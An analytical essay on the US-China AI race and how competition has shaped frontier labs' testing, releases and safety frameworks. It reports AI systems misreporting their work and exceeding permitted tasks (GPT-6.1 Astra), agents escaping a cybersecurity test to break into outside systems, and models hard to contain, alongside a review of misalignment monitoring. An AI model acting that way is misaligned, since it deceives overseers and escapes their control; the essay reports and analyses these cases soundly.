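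Abiri tests the Regulation Sacrifice by asking whether a lead would last, whether rules slow developers down enough to matter, and whether getting ahead without rules makes a country safer.

His evidence on the first is strong. On a popular ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power. America also attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Some of the narrowing may come from tests that had become too easy to separate the best models, but Chinese developers have clearly followed closely.

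The same figures could also support racing. If a rival can close the gap within a year, a lead isn't worth much, but a country that pauses for a year to write rules may fall behind. Abiri replies that a lead of a few months brings a temporary benefit, while the danger from an unsafe system may be permanent. This reply is convincing only if the rival would not do serious harm during its own few months in the lead.

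Abiri's claim that rules needn't slow developers down is harder to assess. He relies on research into environmental regulation, where well-designed standards have sometimes encouraged companies to invent better products. Whether a country must choose between safety and speed depends on the rule. A duty to report accidents probably takes up very little of a developer's time, but a duty to test every new model for six months would be a serious delay, since a record-setting model can lose its lead in weeks.

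During the Cold War, America was in a real nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, yet the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, recommended strict limits for nuclear power. He said no plant should expose people to a risk above 100 deaths a year per million, and designers should aim for one death a year per ten million. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use this history to criticise AI developers who cite an arms race with China as a reason to accept lower standards in military AI. The comparison isn't exact, because Starr's limits applied to power stations rather than weapons, but it shows that a government can keep some of its safety standards unchanged during a real arms race.

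Abiri finds a milder form of the Regulation Sacrifice in China. When Beijing issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept its controls on political content and its security assessments. Reuters judged the result "far less onerous". Both governments are loosening the rules they care least about, and each can cite the other as the reason.

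### What China's government and companies want

Transformer's article argues that Beijing is not racing to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, boost the economy and ease the problems of an ageing population. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Its main state planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that benefit a country when it uses them widely, regardless of who had them first.

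China's actions fit this description. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, which according to Transformer is necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

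Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that neither America nor China was behaving as one would expect in a real race. Governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no public sign that China was trying to beat America to superintelligence. They also noted that America had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and had let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win would hardly do.

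These sources are less independent than they look. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Rendall and colleagues, and Transformer all rely on the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the 2018 warning about race rhetoric. Transformer's article draws mainly on a paper its author co-wrote with him. The Chinese policy documents are public, though, so anyone can check whether these researchers have read them correctly.

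On the other side, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. DeepSeek said in January 2025 that it had trained a leading model for about $6 million, although its full development costs were probably much higher. A company that spends relatively little may therefore still have ambitious goals.

China's leaders also talk about competition, though not about AGI. Beijing has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018, President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the official *People's Daily* that AI is a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes AI as "genuinely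 first-past-the-post" for America and China, though not for other countries.

The main weakness in the argument that China isn't racing is that Beijing may be holding back because it is short of resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to stake everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is why China focuses on applying AI, it might behave differently once it had the chips. Outsiders also can't observe Beijing's internal debates, as Abiri acknowledges, so they have to infer its aims from speeches and published rules.

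On balance, the public evidence suggests that China's government wants technological independence and widespread use of AI more than it wants to reach AGI first, while some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. The fourth assumption behind racing, that another country is racing or soon will be, is therefore doubtful for the Chinese state in 2026, though closer to true for Chinese companies. But American developers' nearest competitors are mostly one another, so they would be under pressure to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

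### If China changed its mind

A supporter of racing can accept all this and still want to race. Leaders can change their intentions quickly, whereas a country that has fallen behind may need years to build power stations, data centres and chip factories. On this view, America should prepare for what China could do, whatever China intends today. In the example, the relevant probability is then the chance that China will start racing before America could respond, which may be well above one third even if China isn't racing now.

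How worrying this is depends on how quickly a country could catch up. America's much larger stock of computing power gives it some protection, and it would probably get some warning because large data centres are hard to hide. Chinese developers have followed closely behind, which suggests that a late start need not be decisive. But if AI systems were already building their successors, a few months' delay might be impossible to make up. The argument is therefore strongest for people who expect very rapid self-improvement.

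A government could prepare for the possibility that a rival will later decide to race, without racing itself. It could build power stations, protect its models from theft, and keep enough computing power in reserve to speed up if it had to. None of this requires a developer to skip a safety test. It still carries some risk, because a rival may find it hard to tell a reserve from a racing programme. Export controls have the same drawback, since they limit China's ability to race but also give it more reason to think that America is racing.

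China can make the same argument about America, and with more force, because it is behind. American leaders already say they intend to win. If the mere possibility that a rival will change its mind justified racing, neither country could ever stop, whatever the other did. A country that wants to avoid this has to make its restraint visible and persuade its rival to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore emphasize verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement.

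### Whether race talk changes public opinion

Abiri and other critics think race talk weakens support for regulation. A researcher could easily test this by describing AI development to some people as a race with China and to others in neutral terms, then asking both groups whether they favour a particular safety rule. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The nearest study is an American survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report. Some participants read a short article arguing that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. Another group read no article. All participants then answered questions about whether America should spend more on military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid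 an arms race.

The article about staying ahead made little difference. Only Musk's warning about war had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military spending by 27%. However, the researchers had already told every participant, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore can't show how hearing about a race affects people, and the researchers didn't ask about safety rules.

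Two other experiments make an effect plausible. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's effect on the environment, which made those people less supportive of regulation. So framing can affect opinions about AI rules, at least for a while. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, reminding Chinese internet users of the technological conflict with America made them more willing to share personal data. People who share data give up some protection, as do people who oppose a safety rule, though the two choices aren't the same.

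Polls suggest that many Americans care about leading in AI but don't want to sacrifice safety for it. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for America to lead the world in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought America was, though many weren't sure. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports that most voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

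Polls of this kind can't show what voters would have said if nobody had mentioned China, but they suggest that fear of China doesn't have to turn people against regulation. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

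## What competition has done to testing, release and safety policies

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2023 it had more than 100 million users and, in Vox's words, had "sparked a race among tech companies" to surpass it. Some of the clearest written evidence that competition makes developers less careful comes from the launches that followed. Executives rarely cite competition in writing as a reason to be less careful, so the evidence for most later cases consists of dates, leaks and the testimony of former staff.

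### Tests and launches from 2023 to 2025

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. The next day, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Within days, the Bing chatbot was threatening some users and declaring its love to others, and Microsoft cut the length of its conversations. That April, The New York Times reported on an internal email in which Microsoft executive Sam Schillace argued that the first company to release a new kind of product tends to win in the long term. He wrote that it would be a fatal error to worry now about "things that can be fixed later". Two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Bard's release because they thought it made false and dangerous statements, but Google released it in March and called it an experiment.

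In his email, Schillace, who had influence over the product, linked competition with a rival to haste and a lower standard of care. The email doesn't show which checks, if any, Microsoft dropped as a result.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its new model, GPT-4o, into about a week, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. It had released GPT-4o on May 13, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in August 2025 allege that Sam Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google. Even if he did not, setting a launch date before the tests are finished is a problem.

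The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine a new model. Testers of GPT-4 had had months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed the pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. The Decoder noted that the company published a revised safety policy shortly afterwards that combined automated tests with in-depth reviews. Automation can save time without weakening the tests when testers already know what to look for, but it helps less with the kind of ability that took GPT-4's testers two months to notice.

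Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report on it about three weeks later. The company had promised governments that it would publish such reports for important new models, and 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking that promise. Google said the first release had been experimental. Competition may have delayed the report, but the only public evidence for that is the order of events. The delay also doesn't prove that Google tested the model late, since it could have finished its tests and been slow to write them up.

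### Models that developers held back in 2026

By 2026 developers were also withholding or delaying models, which a simple account of competition would not predict.

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software. About two months later, on June 9, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with extra safeguards. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. If Anthropic's rivals were near the trend, it could wait two months without losing its lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader likewise takes more precautions when its margin is large.

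OpenAI had no such margin in August. In July, some of its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had also found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its policy calls Critical (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

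OpenAI paused new training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any part of its development for safety reasons. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the company's new monitoring system, in which staff halt whatever set off an alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

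A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that all this had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI released it at the start of September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

OpenAI accepted this delay while its closest rival, Anthropic, was declining to slow down. Only days before, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough, according to Axios, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of hacking concerns. Anthropic arguably did so first when it restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but that model was already finished, while OpenAI also interrupted development.

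On September 28 OpenAI went further and shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes giving a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, and that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

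The timing was awkward for OpenAI. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the same week, acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

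OpenAI had other reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so the model may have been a poor product as well as an unsafe one. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. The decision is good evidence that competition from a close rival doesn't force a company to release everything it builds, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model whose faults its customers couldn't see.

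### Testimony from staff and an outside review

Two employees resigned from Anthropic within about two weeks of each other in late summer 2026. Jon Benton complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, a scientist, warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard. Executives called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's warning, the Associated Press noted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

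Both men had seen the work from inside and gave up their jobs, which makes them more credible than most critics. But their judgements are about the whole industry, and in Business Standard's report neither man named a test that Anthropic had shortened or a release it had rushed. Marks, who also resigned from Anthropic in 2026, came closer to naming a cause when he blamed commercial pressure and fear of competitors.

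On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. These concerns are evidence that capabilities have outrun safeguards, but also of some restraint, because the companies had not released the models.

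In a risk report covering the period up to mid-July 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published a review of that part of the report on October 20. Its best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

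A company that is safe mainly because its models are limited becomes less safe as those models improve, unless its safeguards improve too. Competition brings the model improvements sooner. But METR was assessing how good the safeguards were, and a weak safeguard may result from haste, a hard scientific problem or both.

### Written promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers also publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will have ready before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for its race to the top, and says that some companies have also copied the filters it built to block questions about biological weapons.

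Such a promise disadvantages a company most when its rivals have not made one. All three companies have written policies whose requirements depend partly on what other developers do.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a like-minded rival that nears AGI first. That promise should make it more cautious when such a rival takes the lead. In November 2026, Anthropic had the strongest public model and had long described safety as its purpose, but OpenAI kept competing with it. OpenAI could say that Anthropic does not share its values or that AGI is not near enough, since the charter leaves both judgements to OpenAI.

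OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model with more than "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new version, it may release a model with "High" capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Models with "Critical" capability also require such safeguards during development.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* also contains a section on "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a company adds to what others already impose. If another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards that it requires of itself in the same area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment,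 keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back up that claim. OpenAI wrote that it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It repeated the substance of this policy when it publicly announced the revision.

Rivals can also influence decisions under the framework in a less conspicuous way. Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which means other companies' models and their known safeguards. OpenAI did not require itself to announce when this factor changes a decision. Gradual loosening is therefore more likely to happen through the panel's ordinary judgement than through the marginal-risk clause, which has public conditions.

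*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the revision, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it settles little about levels of assurance. The post also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, and when the evidence about Astra arrived in August, the company was still preparing the next version.

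In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's because it can apply even if no rival releases anything dangerous. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not promise to remain more protective than the rival.

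### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic once made a firmer promise than either of them. Its 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The commitment covered release as well as development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The promise was never quite unconditional. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the October 2024 version that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's April 2025 clause uses much the same reasoning.

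Anthropic also narrowed one requirement of its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in May 2025, the same month it first applied them. It amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, a change that Anthropic (2026) describes as minor. Competition may have had nothing to do with it, but the episode shows how easily a company can edit a voluntary rule just before the rule starts to constrain it.

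On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached the policy's next threshold, the ability to automate AI research to a degree that would call for new safeguards. But it found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that the model had, and thought its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It rewrote the policy two weeks later.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.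 Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic gave other reasons as well. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests no longer showed much about whether the risk was high or low. Laboratory trials were better, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished, which made the results partly out of date. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned may also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security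 for AI models as "currently not possible".

The new policy has three commitments about competitors. Under the first, Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Leads at the frontier have recently lasted weeks, so this commitment will rarely apply.

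The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it does. Under the third, if a competitor adopts a single much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything. Version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, keeps all three.

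In version 3.1 Anthropic also made clear that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, though it is no longer obliged to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He still prefers that it withdraw a promise openly rather than break it quietly.

Anthropic has still acted with some care since then. It withheld Mythos Preview less than two months later and delayed the training of its next model in November. But outsiders can no longer predict when it will withhold a model or delay training.

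| Policy | What a rival does | What the company may or must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter, 2018 | Nears AGI first, with care and shared values | Must stop competing and help | OpenAI judges the conditions |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements | Must announce it and stay more protective |
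| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Does not adopt similar measures | May not adopt them either | No stated minimum |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | Goes ahead with weak safeguards | May go ahead too | Must publish its reasoning |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | Shows strong safeguards, as do all other close rivals | Must match them, delaying if necessary | Needs strong evidence about every rival |

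### How two companies could lower their requirements in turn

Suppose companies A and B both have OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, and both score 10 on a single scale of safeguards. Neither can use the clause, because its rival has comparable safeguards. If B drops to 6 for reasons of its own, A may drop to just above that, say 7. B cannot then use the clause to go lower, since it would have to stay more protective than A. On a strict reading, the clause lets a company lower its safeguards after a careless rival does, but two companies can't use it to keep lowering theirs in response to each other indefinitely.

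This assumes that each knows how good the other's safeguards are. Suppose instead that each underrates its rival by 2 points and aims to stay 1 point above where it believes the rival to be. A takes B's 10 for an 8 and moves to 9. B takes A's 9 for a 7 and moves to 8. A then moves to 7, B to 6 and A to 5, and both have sincerely believed all along that they were the more careful company. The rule for each move is

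new level = rival's true level − error + margin,

so the descent continues for as long as the error is larger than the margin.

Errors of this kind are likely because companies keep many of their safeguards secret. Real safeguards also can't all be measured on one scale. If one company has better filters against misuse and another protects its models better against theft, each can honestly rank itself first.

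Under OpenAI's conditions, rigorous confirmation would reduce the first company's error, sharing information would reduce the second's, and a public announcement would give outsiders a chance to object before the next adjustment. Only the condition about overall risk could completely stop companies from lowering their safeguards step by step, but OpenAI does not specify what it would compare the new risk with. Each step looks small compared with the situation just before it. If a company instead compares each step with the situation before anyone adjusted, the increases add up and at some point it has to stop.

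A third developer could lead both companies to lower their safeguards even if neither misjudged anything. If company C has no policy and releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 3, A and B can each confirm this, announce an adjustment and lower their own safeguards to 4. The condition about overall risk might still prevent this, because two additional weakly protected systems would give criminals two more chances, but a company could argue that anyone who wanted to do harm would have used C's system anyway.

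Anthropic promises to match its competitors only while all of them have strong protections, so the promise would lapse if OpenAI lowered its safeguards far enough. Anthropic could then go ahead by arguing that its models add little to the existing risk. It would have to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the risk report. OpenAI could in turn cite Anthropic's release as a reason to lower its own safeguards again, though only to a level above Anthropic's.

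The descent would then stop at whatever protections Anthropic maintains regardless of its rivals. That minimum is definite for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to keep or improve its present protections. It is least definite for AI that could automate research, which Anthropic considers most dangerous. Anthropic lists several measures it will take for such AI but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the resulting level of safety.

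### The companies' defence

Anthropic defends conditional promises by arguing that a careful company that stops alone only lets less careful ones take the lead. The argument is strong for a long pause. Monitoring is expensive too, and Altman conceded in September 2026 that such measures "have significant costs". He thought they were worth the expense, and added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as the Los Angeles Times reported.

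OpenAI's experience that autumn suggests that a short delay sets a company back less than the argument against slowing down alone implies. OpenAI held up one model for weeks and shelved another while Anthropic kept releasing, yet in November OpenAI's newest model still ranked second in the world. A year-long pause would be different, but people often make the argument as if any delay would lose a company its place at the frontier.

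A conditional promise can also give rivals a reason to be careful in a way that an unconditional one cannot. This happens in a stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back only if the other does. Anthropic's promise to match strong safeguards works like this, but it requires strong evidence about every close competitor, so a single reckless or secretive developer can release Anthropic from it. An unconditional promise avoids this problem, but rivals will give it less weight if they expect the company to rewrite it once it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did.

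### Cause and correlation

In two of these cases, the decision-makers themselves named competition as a reason, Schillace in his email and Anthropic in its policy and its statement to Business Insider. Anthropic's admission is more valuable because a company gains little by confessing that its rivals have changed its principles. It establishes that competition was one cause of the withdrawn promise, alongside ambiguous tests and a lack of regulation. The promise concerned future models, and Anthropic did not say that it had weakened the safeguards on any existing one.

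Several insiders agree that OpenAI's time for testing shrank in 2024 and 2025, so that is fairly well established. The reason is less certain. People close to the tests blamed competition, but OpenAI also had customers waiting and investors to satisfy, and would have had them without a rival. The Gemini report was late during a period of intense competition, but nearly everything the companies did that year happened in the same period, so the timing alone does not show that competition caused the delay.

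Every frontier developer has competitors, so the best available comparison is between the same company's decisions when it was well ahead and when it was not. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when it appeared to have a comfortable lead, which fits the theory that competition reduces caution. OpenAI's delay of Astra does not fit the theory, because OpenAI had no such lead. Models had also become much more dangerous by 2026. That gave companies new reasons to hold them back, so the greater number of delays that year doesn't mean the pressure to release had eased.

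The public record is also skewed. A company announces a delay when it wants credit for caution or can't hide the delay, but outsiders usually learn of a shortened test only if somebody leaks it. The numbers of known delays and shortened tests are therefore weak evidence of how often either happens. Someone with access to a developer's internal schedules could learn much more by comparing each test's planned and actual length and checking whether the cuts came just after a rival announced a launch.

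## Whether the development of AGI is inevitable

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because it expected other developers to carry on. Many people in the industry make a broader claim, that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. They may mean that somebody will build it eventually, that somebody will build it soon, that no single company can prevent it, or that no group of states can. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often defend one with evidence for another.

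### Four meanings of "inevitable"

The easiest claim to defend is that somebody will build AGI some day. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that even this claim rests on assumptions, such as that intelligence doesn't require a living brain. Models that prove famous conjectures have made that assumption much easier to accept. But the claim sets no date. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 also accepts it, and has no reason to call a fifty-year delay futile. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people worried about AI habitually treat any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

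People who say that AGI will come soon are usually extending a trend, and such forecasts can go badly wrong. In 1909, starting from the growth of coal mining, the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The recent trend in AI is much better evidence than his. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

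The trend continues only while people pay for it, though. Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimate that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, so steady progress takes ever more money and staff. AI that does research may reverse this decline within AI research. Even so, a forecast that assumes rising investment can't show that people are unable to cut it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as rapidly approaching "on our current path" but "far from inevitable".

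The claim that no single company can prevent AGI has the best support. Several developers are close to the frontier, and the leader has lately been only weeks ahead, so if it shut down, its rivals would soon reach the same point.

This evidence has little bearing on what states could do, because the American and Chinese governments have authority over all the main developers and could together do what no company can do alone. According to Fudan University, Anthropic likewise argued in a report that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a simultaneous, verified pause in several countries, including America and China.

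### The case that nobody can stop it

The case for inevitability starts from what AGI would be worth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he had estimated its cash value at $14 quadrillion or more, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach (2026), who studied that hearing and five others in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, notes that Russell did not explain the figure there. The argument doesn't depend on that figure, because companies are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year and governments also have military reasons to want AGI.

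Knowledge is also hard to take back. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because algorithms are public and anyone can send software abroad at the press of a button. He was right about existing methods and models, but more capable models still have to be trained, and that takes computing power, which can't be copied like software.

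The hardest problem with stopping AI development is enforcement. In January 2026, Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He said that if one company stopped, others would continue, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody can make them stop. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Zvi complained that Amodei didn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later.

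Amodei's argument is strong against a pause that only democracies observe, but weaker against one that China might want for its own safety, particularly since Beijing seems more interested in using AI widely than in reaching AGI first. If the export controls he supports would hold China back, states have some power over how fast other states build AI.

Amodei's view of what is possible has changed. In January he saw a path only to "a slight moderation" in development, but by September he was proposing that developers and governments slow down together. In November he still rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The second and third arguments are reasons not to want a pause. The first makes a pause infeasible only if those states would refuse to join it. He added that if Anthropic ever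 stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop".

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace thinks people overestimate how strongly money drives technology. She lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed out of caution or for ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Useful work can stall even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from the mould until 1939.

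Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, collected military examples of restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. America, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the dangerous weapons that appeared and forget the ones nobody built.

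Maas's wider survey contained about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he warned that many needed much more analysis. Some may not be restraint. For example, he attributes the early decline of electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries could explain it just as well.

Three cases show what restraint has depended on. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments. They resumed most of the work after agreeing on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in California. Their field was small, relied heavily on public money and had little to sell yet, so they had less to lose from a pause than an AI company would. They also had a clear condition for ending the pause.

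Many countries have refrained from genetically altering babies, without any agreement between them, even though Grace thinks that genetic alteration could make them more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him, and other countries did not rush to follow. His violation harmed few people, so the restraint survived it, but a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might cause the disaster that the ban was meant to prevent.

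The first countries that could build nuclear weapons did not hold back, but later ones more often did. America began its project out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and the Soviet Union caught up within four years. Inspectors could later check whether other countries were making bomb material, which requires large and unusual plants. By contrast, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly continued its programme.

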